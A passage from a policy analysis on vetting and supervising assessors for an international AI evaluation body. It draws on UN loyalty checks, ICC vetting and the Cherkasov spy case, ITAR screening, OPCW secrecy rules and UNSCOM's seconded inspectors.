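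India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France had reservations about accepting the jurists' conclusions in full. Some delegates said privately that UN staff would become so subject to their own governments that an independent service could not survive. Matthews thought most states would support the jurists only if they became convinced that American support for the UN depended on it.

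The General Assembly avoided the question in its resolution of 1 April 1953, which quoted Article 100 and expressed confidence in the Secretary-General but did not mention the executive order. By November a few other governments had also sent the Secretary-General derogatory information about their own nationals, according to a United Nations personnel report (1953). The Soviet Union controlled its nationals at the UN far more tightly than the United States or these other governments did.

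### What the dismissed employees won

The new board played no part in the Secretariat's first loyalty dismissals, which happened earlier, during the grand jury and Senate investigations. By November 1953 the board had not yet sent the UN any opinions. Investigators had forwarded some information, such as convictions for ordinary crimes, but none of it concerned loyalty.

Twenty-one of them appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, a court for disputes between the UN and its staff. One applicant argued that a plea under the Fifth Amendment broke no staff regulation and that Americans had not surrendered their constitutional rights by joining the UN, in a judgment published by the United Nations. The results, announced in August 1953, depended largely on the type of contract:

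| Type of case | Appeals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent appointment ended | 10 | Employee won all 10 |
| Temporary appointment ended | 10 | Employee won 1 |
| Summary dismissal for misconduct | 1 | Sent back because the earlier appeal was irregular |

The Secretary-General could end a permanent appointment only for reasons set out in the regulations, but he had wide discretion over temporary staff if he had no improper motive. The tribunal also held that membership in a political party alone could not justify dismissal. An AI body that hired its assessors on short contracts would leave them much more exposed to this sort of pressure.

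None of the eleven successful applicants got their jobs back. The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of them, but Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie in April 1953, refused, as the tribunal's statute then allowed, so the tribunal awarded them money instead. The eleven received between $4,730 and $40,000 each in compensation, a total of $170,730, plus back pay and legal costs. One also received pension rights.

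The United States then tried to stop the payments. It and Greece argued that the General Assembly could refuse to honour the awards, while France, Britain and the Netherlands argued that it could not, according to a 1954 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Assembly asked for an advisory opinion, and the court advised by nine votes to three that the Assembly could not refuse.

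In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice reasoned that the Assembly had created the Tribunal as a real court whose judgments were final. The Secretary-General signed employment contracts on behalf of the whole UN, so the Tribunal's judgments about them bound the whole UN, including the Assembly. According to the Court's own summary, the judges answered the objection that the Assembly controlled the budget by saying that it had no choice about paying for existing obligations.

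The ruling protected the tribunal's independence but offered little protection against national vetting. Neither court decided whether the American checks were compatible with Article 100. The tribunal said it had no power to judge whether an agreement between the Secretary-General and a member state was valid under the Charter, even if the agreement had influenced a dismissal. In December 1953 the Assembly had also changed the tribunal's statute so that compensation would normally be limited to two years' salary, which made it cheaper to dismiss an employee whom a powerful member state disliked.

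### How advice became a veto

The government always maintained that the loyalty board only gave advice, but for a rejected American the effect would have been much the same as a binding decision. Officials told a congressional committee in the early 1960s that the UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were complete. They also said that, as of 1963, the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds but had in many instances decided not to select someone for that reason. The checks therefore mostly affected applicants who were never hired and so had no contract to defend before the tribunal.

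David Ozonoff, a doctor and public health expert, challenged this system. In 1970 he had applied to spend six months at the WHO writing a monograph. The FBI investigated his background, the State Department made inquiries abroad, and the government cleared him several months later. WHO officials later said they wanted to hire him again, but the WHO would not process his application until he submitted to another check. The WHO apparently had no similar agreement with any other country.

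The federal appeals court in Boston ruled for Ozonoff in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984). The judges thought a finding of doubtful loyalty would very probably keep an applicant from getting the job, and they had seen no evidence that international organizations routinely ignored such findings. They reasoned that applicants would therefore avoid any speech or association that might count against them, even if the law protected it.

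The court focused on two items in the board's list, advocacy of sedition and advocacy of revolution. "Revolution" could cover rapid but peaceful constitutional change, and one dictionary definition of sedition included speaking against an established government. The court held that the order violated the constitutional protection of free speech when applied to WHO applicants. It did not decide whether the president had the power to run such a programme.

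### William Hinton's twenty months

William Hinton was a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books on China. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hired him in 1980 as a consultant on a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia. The US government cleared him that year and again in 1981 and 1982. He applied again for 1983 and heard nothing. The FAO told him it could not complete his appointment without the loyalty report, and he lost the work.

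Hinton sued in early 1984. The court held a conference on 28 March, and his clearance arrived eight days later, after a delay of about twenty months. His first FAO appointment had lasted only six months. He blamed the delay on his political writing and speeches. The government disputed this, and the court did not decide what caused the delay.

Meanwhile, he had returned to the same grasslands in 1983 as a Chinese government employee. American officials had therefore made him more dependent on Beijing, even if they were worried about his closeness to it.

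The delay had the same effect as a refusal but gave him nothing to appeal. The loyalty board had to offer a hearing before it issued an adverse opinion, but it never issued such an opinion in his case, so it never had to offer him a hearing. An official who wanted to exclude someone from a short assignment could do so by leaving the file unprocessed. AI assessments could be over within weeks, so an AI body would be especially vulnerable to this. The agreement could set a deadline after which the body may appoint the person without an answer, although a hostile government would then have an incentive to refuse quickly.

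In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found almost every part of the order too vague or too broad. The order did not require anyone to check the accuracy of derogatory information, and even someone who received a clearance could not find out what officials had passed to the employer. The judge also pointed out that relations between countries change. A diplomat who had once argued for friendlier relations with a country might look disloyal years later, after a change of policy. An American AI researcher could face the same problem if he had worked with a Chinese laboratory when the U.S. government welcomed such work.

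### The government's defence, and the missing spies

According to the order's preamble, the government's interest was in keeping spies and subversives off the UN's staff. The judge in Hinton's case accepted that this interest was important, but objected that the government investigated every American applicant, regardless of the job, and made no effort to identify the positions where a disloyal person could do harm.

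The government also argued that Americans in international organizations were "de facto" representatives of the United States. Its most basic rationale, according to the judge, was fair representation. Without a loyalty check, the FAO might put Hinton on a team intended to balance its members' interests and wrongly assume that it was "fairly representing the interests of the United States on that team". This makes some sense, because governments do watch how many of their nationals get posts and may regard those posts as theirs. But UN staff are not supposed to represent any country's interests, so the argument contradicted the promise in Article 100. The judge thought it turned loyalty into a test of political orthodoxy.

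If the United States defended its checks on American assessors in these terms under an AI agreement, China could reasonably conclude that the Americans on the international staff were there to represent Washington. China would then have a good excuse to treat Chinese assessors the same way.

There is little evidence that the programme caught spies. The grand jury whose investigation helped to produce it indicted nobody, and neither had a second grand jury by November 1953. The one loyalty dismissal reported by 1963 might have involved espionage, but nothing in the testimony cited by the court indicates this. In Ozonoff's case the government could not identify any tangible harm to American security that might come from leaving people like him unchecked. The checks may have deterred some spies from applying, and officials might have kept a success secret. Still, the programme ran for more than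 thirty years, and the government had to defend it in court twice, so even one public example of a spy it had caught would have helped.

A better-designed check could avoid some of these failures. Both courts left open whether the president had power to regulate such employment, and both treated sensitive positions differently from ordinary ones. A person reading graded answers about how to make a pathogen would clearly hold a sensitive position. The government would probably have a stronger case if it limited its check to named posts of that kind, defined the conduct that counted against an applicant and allowed a prompt hearing. The check would still test loyalty to the United States, so it would not reassure a rival country.

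### The order's status since 1986

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania declared the whole order invalid and prohibited its enforcement. The Office of Personnel Management, which had taken over the Civil Service Commission's part in the checks, had proposed clearer regulations in March 1986, shortly before the ruling. The judge found that these would fix only some of the faults and said the entire programme needed an overhaul.

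The order nevertheless has not been revoked. The consolidated text in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) lists amendments but no revocation. A copy of the Code of Federal Regulations checked in May 2026 still contained *Operations of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board*, with its sections on officers, hearings and grounds for decisions. Unless a later court lifted the injunction, the government cannot enforce the order. A president who wanted to vet American assessors for an AI body would need to issue a new one.

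## What an international body can check without investigative powers

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes, vets its own staff without a police force or intelligence service. Its investigations have angered governments with capable spies, including Russia's. An AI body that chose not to rely on national clearances would start from much the same position.

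The International Criminal Court vets people only after it has chosen them for a job, according to *Working for Justice* (2026), its presentation for applicants. In 2025 it received 50,587 applications for 219 vacancies, so it could hardly have vetted everyone. It calls the process a "Personnel Security Clearance", although no government makes the decision. According to its vacancy notices, the process includes at least two checks, one on the information in the candidate's personal history form and one on criminal records.

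### Papers, referees and interviews

Identity documents come first, because every later check depends on the name in them. They show who a government says the candidate is. Document examiners can often spot a forgery, but a government that wants to place an agent can issue a real passport in an invented name. An agent can also use false birth records to get a passport from another country, which will then confirm in good faith that the passport is genuine.

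The Court's vetting officers also ask universities and licensing bodies whether certificates are authentic, and ask current and former employers about the candidate's performance and integrity, according to a September job notice for one such officer (International Criminal Court, 2026). These checks should expose people who exaggerate their careers, and would work well on AI specialists, whose papers and co-authors are mostly public. But they work badly when the referee answers to a government. For example, a university institute could confirm that a scientist had spent five years there when she had really worked in a military laboratory, and a foreign vetting officer might have no other source to ask.

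A police certificate states that one country's files hold no conviction under the candidate's name. It normally leaves out mere suspicions, and someone who has lived in four countries needs four certificates. The issuing state can also supply a clean certificate for an agent it wants hired or a damaging one for a person it wants kept out. Russia has opened criminal cases against the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and several of its judges (Human Rights Watch, 2023), so a Russian check on any of them would presumably list them as wanted. An international body therefore has to decide how far to trust each government's records, and it may have to explain that decision to a member state.

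Interviews depend less on governments. The Court's officers question candidates when the paperwork leaves gaps or contradictions. In 2016 they also travelled to interview all field interpreters and language staff before hiring them, according to a Court notice (International Criminal Court, 2016). A good interviewer can uncover a hidden job, a debt or a frightened relative. A trained intelligence officer will have rehearsed his answers, though, and the interviewer needs enough experience to notice. The vetting post that the Court advertised in September 2026 required a secondary school diploma and six years of relevant experience, and the contract ran only until the end of December.

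### Declarations, searches and private investigators

A declaration of finances and interests can reveal shareholdings, consultancies and relatives in the industry. But candidates fill it in themselves, and a body with no access to bank records will seldom catch an omission. The declaration still has some value because, if an omission later comes to light, the body could dismiss the assessor for lying on the form without having to prove what the hidden money was for.

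That works only if the form asks clear questions. The Court's internal watchdog, the Independent Oversight Mechanism (2025), reported that several of the Court's legal instruments mention conflicts of interest but that none formally defines them or gives detailed guidance on managing them. The Independent Oversight Mechanism (2023) described an earlier incident in which a formal document stated that a staff member was employed by a lawyer in an active case before the Court. The Registrar suspended the person, and the watchdog took almost twelve weeks to establish that the two had only discussed a future collaboration. An AI body would often face such cases, because many of its candidates would have worked with AI companies.

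Searches of public sources work unusually well for AI researchers, because their papers list their employers, co-authors and often their funders. Company registers and conference programmes add more. Vetting officers at the Court use such material to check candidates' accounts of themselves and to look for risks to the Court's reputation. But candidates produce much of their own public record and can start building it years in advance, and a state can remove entries from registers it controls.

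An international body could also hire a commercial screening firm, which can visit courthouses, read local registers and interview old colleagues. Each country's law limits what the firm may do. In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the report's nature and scope, obtain written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization concerned with economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want a suspected agent to read the assessment.

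Private investigators face greater risks in China. The Coalition for the ICC's *Vetting for all ICC and ASP elections* lists a December 2022 panel on vetting candidates for the Court, at which a managing director of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, spoke. In March 2023 the firm said that Chinese authorities had detained all five employees of its Beijing office and closed its operations there. A screening firm might therefore be able to investigate American assessors thoroughly but Chinese assessors hardly at all. Beijing would object that this was unfair, and Washington would see no use in the screening. The firm might also have clients among the companies whose models the body assessed.

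### Checks on candidates for the Court's elected posts

The Court's judges, prosecutor, registrar and their deputies go through a more thorough procedure. During the 2020 selection of a prosecutor, allegations about some candidates spread through social media and the press because there was no system for examining them, according to the Coalition for the ICC, a network of campaign groups. Member states improvised at first, and under the 2021 rules of the Assembly of States Parties, the Court's governing body, the Prosecutor supervised the background check on candidates to be his own deputies. The Assembly of States Parties (2023) then adopted a permanent procedure by consensus. The Independent Oversight Mechanism is using it for the first time on candidates for the December 2026 judicial election.

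The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the establishment of a permanent due diligence* (2023) contains the draft that the members agreed. Under it, candidates fill in a detailed questionnaire and consent to contact with former employers and employees, state authorities and universities. The watchdog checks their criminal, academic and employment records and searches open sources. Where feasible, it also speaks to people who worked for or with them. Human Rights Watch values these conversations because they can reveal things that appear in no document.

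Anyone may also send in allegations through a confidential channel, which stays open for at least 60 days. The watchdog puts any allegation it judges credible and serious to the candidate, and reports any concerns to the Assembly's presidency. Its findings are only advisory, and the states decide how to vote.

The procedure has limits that the watchdog and the states acknowledge:

- The watchdog's ordinary investigations are "strictly limited" to whether the Court's own personnel and elected officials obey its rules, according to the International Criminal Court's *Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM)*. Most candidates are outsiders, so it needs their consent. If they refuse, it can recommend dropping them.
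- States promise to answer its questions promptly, but the procedure sets no penalty for a state that ignores them.
- It accepts anonymous complaints about serving staff, whom it can investigate internally, but not about candidates. Several states wanted to allow them, and others replied that this would require a different mandate and more money.
- It did not design the process. Hedaraly (2021), then its head, told two human rights organizations that the Assembly's Bureau had set the first version and that the timetable was "quite limited". In 2025 the watchdog was still asking for permanent extra resources, partly for these checks.

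For an AI body, the definition of misconduct matters more than any of these. It covers human rights violations, harassment, abuse of authority, discrimination, bullying, and serious ethical or legal breaches such as fraud. Secretly reporting to a government might count as a serious ethical or legal breach, but someone would first have to find out and complain. Victims of harassment or fraud may come forward, but a competent spy tries to give colleagues no reason to complain.

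The confidential channel would also be awkward to copy, because it depends on the Court publishing the candidates' names and asking their former workplaces to publicize the channel. Publishing the names of people who will soon read hazardous AI evidence would show intelligence services whom to approach.

### The Cherkasov case

In April 2022 a man travelling as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a 33-year-old Brazilian, flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the Court. The AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, had concluded that he was Sergey Vladimirovich Cherkasov, a 36-year-old officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It reported this to the Dutch immigration service, which refused him entry and put him on the first flight back to Brazil. The AIVD also informed the Court, and it made the case public in June.

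He was an "illegal", an officer who operates under a false foreign identity with no visible link to his embassy. The AIVD says that building such an identity generally takes years. It published a four-page description of his invented life, including a childhood in Niterói, near Rio de Janeiro. Bellingcat's *The Brazilian Candidate* (2022) traced what he had done under the false name. He studied political science at Trinity College Dublin from 2014 to 2018 and took a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in 2020. He also wrote a blog with conventional pro-Western opinions, in which he called Vladimir Putin a "cancer". One of his Johns Hopkins professors wrote him a reference for the internship.

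The Court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. The AIVD thought an intern could have gathered intelligence, recruited sources, arranged access to the Court's computer systems and perhaps influenced its proceedings.

The Court's ordinary checks would probably have cleared him. He had studied at both universities, and they would have confirmed it. The professor's letter was sincere. Any police certificate in the name of Ferreira would presumably have been clean, and his Facebook page had hundreds of friends from Brazil and his two universities. A sceptical researcher might have noticed that most of the thousands of comments on his blog were spam, but that would have been a weak reason to reject an intern.

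Evidence of his real identity existed outside the intelligence services. Bellingcat had downloaded copies of leaked Russian databases years earlier, and in them it found records of his train journeys between Kaliningrad and Moscow from 2005 to 2008 and of three flights within Russia in the summer of 2015, after his first year in Dublin. Someone had apparently removed the same entries from the databases still in use. But the records were under the name Cherkasov, which Bellingcat knew to look for only after the AIVD had published it. The Court's best chance of detecting the false identity would have been to send somebody to Niterói to look for people who remembered Ferreira as a child, which few employers do when hiring an intern.

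The International Criminal Court still recruits interns, including for the office that does its vetting. A notice open until the end of 2026 offers up to six months of unpaid work in that office, on tasks that include open-source research and help with risk assessments. Applicants must have less than three years of relevant experience and must send scanned degrees, transcripts and two reference letters, all of which Cherkasov could have supplied. The Court has also stopped hiring nationals of non-member states such as Russia, which makes a false passport from a member state such as Brazil more useful.

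#### The host state's intelligence service

Cherkasov was caught by the AIVD, the host country's intelligence service, rather than by the Court. The AIVD already worked with the Court. The vetting post advertised in 2016 involved daily contact with the AIVD and Interpol about the screening they provided. The September 2026 notice for a similar post mentions neither, although the Court's security section still works with the host country's security agencies.

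The Dutch government supports the Court and had its own strong reasons to stop Russian espionage. It refused Cherkasov entry because he threatened Dutch national security. If an officer of an allied service had applied for the same internship, the AIVD might not have been looking for him, might not have considered him a threat to the Netherlands, and might have found it embarrassing to tell the Court. The Court could not have known which of these had happened.

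An AI body would face this problem wherever it put its headquarters. In The Hague, the AIVD and its partners would probably scrutinize Chinese assessors much more closely than American ones. The host could also turn an assessor away at the airport on secret evidence, which would give it a right of refusal that the agreement had not granted. A host close to Beijing would have the opposite bias. A country friendly with both sides might treat their assessors more evenly, but its intelligence service would have to be good enough to find a GRU officer with two genuine degrees. Services that good usually work closely with one of the great powers.

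The agreement could require the host to warn the body of any threat, whichever state was behind it, and to explain its reasons to a small security committee before barring anyone. The duty to warn would be almost impossible to enforce, but the duty to explain would make it harder for the host to use immigration law to remove an inconvenient assessor.

### Screening for contacts in place of nationality

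The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for military equipment and technical data, include a way to screen staff that does not require state powers. Section 126.18 lets approved foreign companies, governments and international organizations share unclassified items with employees who hold other nationalities, as long as they guard against diversion. They can rely on a clearance from the host government, or they can screen the employees themselves for "substantive contacts" with a list of restricted countries that includes China and Russia and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

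Substantive contacts include regularly traveling to a listed country, staying in contact with its agents or nationals, having business relationships or a home there, or receiving a salary from there. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but an employee with such contacts is presumed to pose a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published after Washington briefly restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, proposes that AI companies adapt this test. For most employees, companies would simply check immigration status and official lists. They would review the contacts of employees who query unreleased models or run biological or cyber evaluations. The few who could copy a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a government investigation. An assessor would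 belong in at least the second group.

The idea has advantages for a body with worldwide membership because staff would be assessed on their conduct, which an honest person can explain, rather than their birthplace, which nobody can change. A Chinese-born researcher who has lived in Toronto for twenty years, and whose parents have joined her there, would probably pass, while a Canadian who consults every month for a company in Shenzhen might not. A nationality rule would wrongly exclude the researcher and admit the consultant.

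However, contact with Chinese nationals is normal in AI research. Just Security cites a count in which 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had first degrees from China, and 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. A screener who applied the list literally would flag much of the field, so someone would have to judge which friendships mattered. An international body has little information for that judgement beyond what candidates report about their own travel and income. Just Security proposes that the American government help by keeping the sensitive information and giving the companies a recommendation. That might suit an American company, but an international body would again be accepting a government's verdict without the reasons.

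Cherkasov would also have passed a check of his contacts. His cover identity, Ferreira, had no declared ties to Russia, and the 2015 flights were in another man's name.

The most serious difficulty is vetting the assessors whom rival states nominate. A professor at Tsinghua University lives in China, draws a Chinese salary and sees Chinese nationals every day, so she fails every part of the American test. A Stanford professor would likewise fail every part of a Chinese version. If the body adopted either country's list, it would exclude one side's assessors, and if it listed no countries, it would have nothing to screen for.

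A body could instead ask every assessor whether they have worked for, taken money from or reported to any government's intelligence or military service, including their own government's. Chinese and American candidates could both pass that test. But the body would rely heavily on honest answers, and many of the people best qualified to read biological or cyber evidence have done defence work. The test therefore looks most useful for permanent staff from countries outside the US-China rivalry, and least useful for the assessors the two rivals would worry about most.

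### After the assessor starts work

Probation lets managers see how a new recruit handles documents, deadlines and disagreement. It can expose carelessness, which probably causes more leaks than espionage does. It will not expose someone like Cherkasov, who spent eight years building his false identity as Ferreira, and his internship would probably have ended before a normal probation period did. Managers can also falsify the result to keep a friend or a specialist they cannot replace. Probation is safer if new assessors begin with old or harmless test material, but the body would then be paying scarce experts without getting the work it hired them to do.

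Monitoring is the only tool an international body can use almost as well as a government can, because the body owns the building and the computers. The International Criminal Court (2025) listed "insider risk management" among the duties of its security chief. A monitoring system for AI evidence could record which transcripts each assessor opened, for how long, and whether she opened files unrelated to her case. Just Security points out that ordinary access logs are not enough if staff can query a model directly, because the model can produce dangerous information that was never stored in a file. The body would then have to record every question and answer.

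Monitoring cannot detect what someone has memorized, and a score or a short list of successful jailbreaks is easy to remember. System administrators or hackers could also alter the logs. In September 2023 intruders broke into the International Criminal Court's systems in an espionage attack, and the Court could not at first confirm who they were. The state that holds the evidence might ask for its own live copy of the logs as a safeguard, but it would then see which passages the assessors kept rereading and could work out what they suspected before they reached a finding.

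Secrecy undertakings establish what staff have promised but provide no information about the staff themselves. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their official duties. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency's inspectors wider access, requires the agency to maintain a strict regime for protecting such information, including conditions of employment and procedures for handling breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors approves and periodically reviews this regime.

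The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. Its confidentiality annex requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Managers must consider an employee's record of protecting secrets when evaluating performance. The annex also states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff.

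A five-year secrecy undertaking may be long enough to protect the layout of a chemical plant. It may also be enough for a measurement of an AI model's capability, since newer models will have overtaken that model by then. But an AI body would need a lifelong undertaking for correct answers about making a pathogen, because they will be just as dangerous in thirty years.

Some people break such promises for reasons that no background check looks for. In February 2020, after internal documents about its inquiry into a chemical attack at Douma in Syria had leaked, the OPCW announced that an investigation had found two former inspectors in breach of their confidentiality obligations. Both disputed the Douma inquiry's conclusions. AI evaluations also involve contested judgements, and an assessor who believed that colleagues had wrongly passed a dangerous model might feel a duty to publish the evidence.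 A confidential way to record and escalate dissent would probably prevent more leaks of this kind than a longer vetting questionnaire.

### Sanctions

An international body can reprimand, suspend, fine or dismiss its staff. The Court has acted fairly quickly when the evidence was clear. In December 2022 an insurer complained that an employee had submitted false medical claims. The Independent Oversight Mechanism established that the employee had committed fraud of more than €150,000 against two insurers, and recommended that the Court refer the case to national authorities. The Registrar dismissed the employee in May 2023.

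The threat of dismissal does not deter someone who is leaving anyway. In June 2024 the Court's watchdog received a complaint suggesting that an employee had broken confidentiality. It opened a full investigation that October, and the employee indicated that they would soon stop working for the Court. In August 2025 the watchdog concluded that the employee had disclosed information to an outsider, but by then it could only recommend a note in the personnel file. Its reports describe several other cases that ended with a note on file after a resignation, some with an instruction to alert the watchdog if the person applied again.

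A note in a file in The Hague would do little harm to an assessor who had handed a rival's test transcripts to his own government, and he might even be promoted at home.

Waiving immunity goes further. Staff of international organizations usually cannot be sued or prosecuted for what they do in their official capacity, but this protection belongs to the organization. The chemical weapons annex allows the OPCW's Director-General to waive it in cases of serious breach. Even then, as with national clearance, some state must hold the leaker, want to prosecute him, and have a law that covers the leak. Secrecy laws mostly protect a government's own secrets, so a willing prosecutor might find that passing on an international body's documents broke no law in his country. Cherkasov's case shows how far punishment depends on states. The Court had no part in trying him. Brazil convicted him of using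 false documents, and American prosecutors charged him in 2023 with acting as a foreign agent while he was a student in Washington.

Negotiators could close the gap in the law by copying, almost word for word, a clause from the treaty that set up Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. The clause requires each member state to treat a breach of Euratom's secrecy rules as a breach of its own, and to start proceedings against anyone within its jurisdiction who commits one if the European Commission or another member concerned asks it to. This would help against an assessor who sold a file to criminals, but it would do little about a leak that the assessor's own government had asked for.

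## Seconded national experts and career international staff

An agreement cannot stop a government from asking one of its nationals for a file, but it can determine whether that government also employs the person it asks. Seconded experts remain employed by their governments, while career international staff give up that employment. The UN has used both arrangements, including one after the other for the same job in Iraq.

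| | Seconded expert | Career international staff |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the home government | The international body |
| Who can recall the person | The home government, at any time | No government; the body can dismiss staff under its own rules |
| Whose secrets they already know | Their government's, often from recent work | Perhaps a former employer's, growing older each year |
| What awaits them afterwards | A post, promotion and pension at home | Another contract, or a search for work |
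| Who vetted them | The home government, before lending them | The body, with any national clearance it asks for |

Some staff do not fit neatly into either category. A government can second someone whom the international body then pays, and NATO's own employees still need security clearance from their home countries.

A seconded expert's knowledge of his government's secrets makes him both useful and risky. A scientist who has worked on his country's biological defences knows which steps in making a weapon are hard, so he would judge a model's answers better than most university virologists. He would also notice if a rival's model gave information that his own laboratory did not have. When he went home, his colleagues would want to hear about it, and his clearance would allow him to tell them. A career employee gradually loses touch with government secrets, so she poses less of a risk but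 is also less useful.

### Khrushchev, Hammarskjöld and neutral officials

In September 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who objected to how Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld was running the UN's intervention in the Congo, proposed replacing him with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states. The following April he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". If he was right, no secretariat could be independent, and the fair solution was to give each bloc its own officials and let them veto one another's decisions.

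Hammarskjöld replied in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He agreed that officials have sympathies and convictions, but asked them to recognize these and keep them out of their decisions, as judges must. If an official's respect for law and truth then led to conflict with a government, Hammarskjöld saw that conflict as a sign of neutrality.

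Hammarskjöld also discussed secondment. The commission that prepared the UN's founding in 1945 had doubted that officials on loan would put the international interest first while their future depended on their governments. He still wanted some of them for short tasks that needed diplomatic or technical knowledge, but he thought the Secretariat would come under serious strain if they made up more than about a third of it. He also advised against giving them work in which their nationality might embarrass them or the parties. An AI body would find that advice hard to follow, because it would most want to borrow government scientists to read evidence from rival countries, where their nationality would matter most.

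Khrushchev's claim is too strong if he meant that nobody can refuse his own government. The Commission official whom Hungarian intelligence approached in Brussels said that he had refused. But a rival state has to decide whether to hand over a file before it knows how the assessor will behave. Hammarskjöld's comparison with judges is more helpful than his appeal to integrity, because people trust judges partly for reasons they can check. Judges usually have secure posts and give their reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn their rulings. An AI body could give its assessors secure posts, but it could not publish reasons that quoted dangerous transcripts, so it would need a second assessor from another country to read the same file and review the finding.

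### Soviet officials on loan and the Yakimetz case

The Soviet Union staffed its share of UN posts on Khrushchev's principle. Moscow chose which of its nationals worked there, lent them on fixed terms and called them home after a few years. The UN paid their salaries, although Western governments and former Soviet staff reported that these officials had to hand part of the money to Moscow. An official on the UN's payroll could therefore still depend on his government.

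Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, lost his UN post after he broke with Moscow. He joined the UN in 1977 on a five-year contract and worked on Russian translations, then on programme planning. In December 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service, and the UN put him on leave with full pay. The head of his office wanted to extend his contract again, but the Secretary-General let it expire that December. UN officials told Yakimetz that his government had released him for only one year, and that he could not expect a renewal unless all the original parties were involved.

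He relied on a General Assembly resolution of December 1982, which promised staff with five years' continuous service on fixed terms "every reasonable consideration for a career appointment". In 1984 a majority of the UN Administrative Tribunal rejected his claim, reasoning that a secondment is an arrangement among the official, the organization and the government, and that he had no right to expect a career post when it ended. The majority also accepted that the Secretary-General had given his case reasonable consideration.

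The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in an advisory opinion of May 1987. It found, by eleven votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error about the UN Charter. Judge Stephen Schwebel, an American who dissented, thought the Secretary-General had given so much weight to the missing Soviet consent that he had not really considered Yakimetz for a career post.

The rulings did not give governments a formal veto over the later careers of people they had lent. Still, Yakimetz lost his job after he quarrelled with his government, even though his office wanted to keep him. An AI assessor on loan would know this when writing a finding that his government disliked. The agreement could allow seconded assessors to compete for career posts without their government's consent. A government that feared defections might then lend only people with close family at home, or stop lending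 its best scientists.

### The 1997 decision on free staff

Other states objected that secondment was unfair. As peacekeeping expanded in the early 1990s, governments lent military officers to UN headquarters at no charge, until more than a hundred worked in the peacekeeping department. Most came from wealthy countries, which could afford to keep paying them. Developing countries complained that these states were in effect buying posts.

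In resolution 51/243 of September 1997, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to phase out such staff quickly. It allowed temporary exceptions for very specialized skills that the UN lacked and for urgent needs.

The UN struggled to replace the officers it lost. The Assembly paid for some new posts, but in 2000 a review panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi counted only 32 military officers at headquarters planning and guiding the work of 27,000 troops. An AI body that refused free staff would need enough money to hire its own from the start. It would also have to keep any exception for specialized skills narrow, because almost everyone who can read hazardous AI evidence has them.

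### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had no regular budget, so it borrowed almost everything. Governments paid its professional staff, while the UN paid the secretaries and clerks and gave inspectors about $100 a day for local costs, Ewen Buchanan told the Yale-UN Oral History (2001). The British Foreign Office paid Buchanan's salary at UNSCOM, and he later became the public information officer of UNSCOM's successor.

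UNSCOM could borrow staff from governments quickly. The first inspection began on 9 June 1991, about two months after the Council's resolution, according to *UNSCOM* (Jacobs, 1999). Jacobs later led some of the inspections. "We just asked people to come and they came," Buchanan said. When UNSCOM needed a photo interpreter for six months, it asked a government for one.

Many countries lent UNSCOM their best experts in the early years but tended to offer less experienced ones later, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a retrospective by its successor, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM could not always get the same inspectors back for a second visit, so new ones spent much of their time learning about the sites. Some staffing gaps also lasted for years. UNSCOM hired no full-time biologist until 1994, and Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995.

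UNSCOM's results were still substantial. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001), a former British commissioner, cites a British government count that includes 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. He says that UNSCOM disposed of more weaponry than the 1991 bombing campaign did.

#### What went back to governments

The State Department lent Charles Duelfer to UNSCOM in 1993, and he served as its deputy chairman until it closed. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), the interviewer asked how much of UNSCOM's information went back to governments through their nationals. "Frankly, a lot," Duelfer replied. Inspectors signed an agreement not to take instructions from governments or share information without permission, but Duelfer had no doubt that many of them talked when they got home.

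When he mentioned that "we" had arranged to interview a man who had left Iraq, the interviewer asked whether he meant the Americans or UNSCOM. "I had a divided mind on this," he said.

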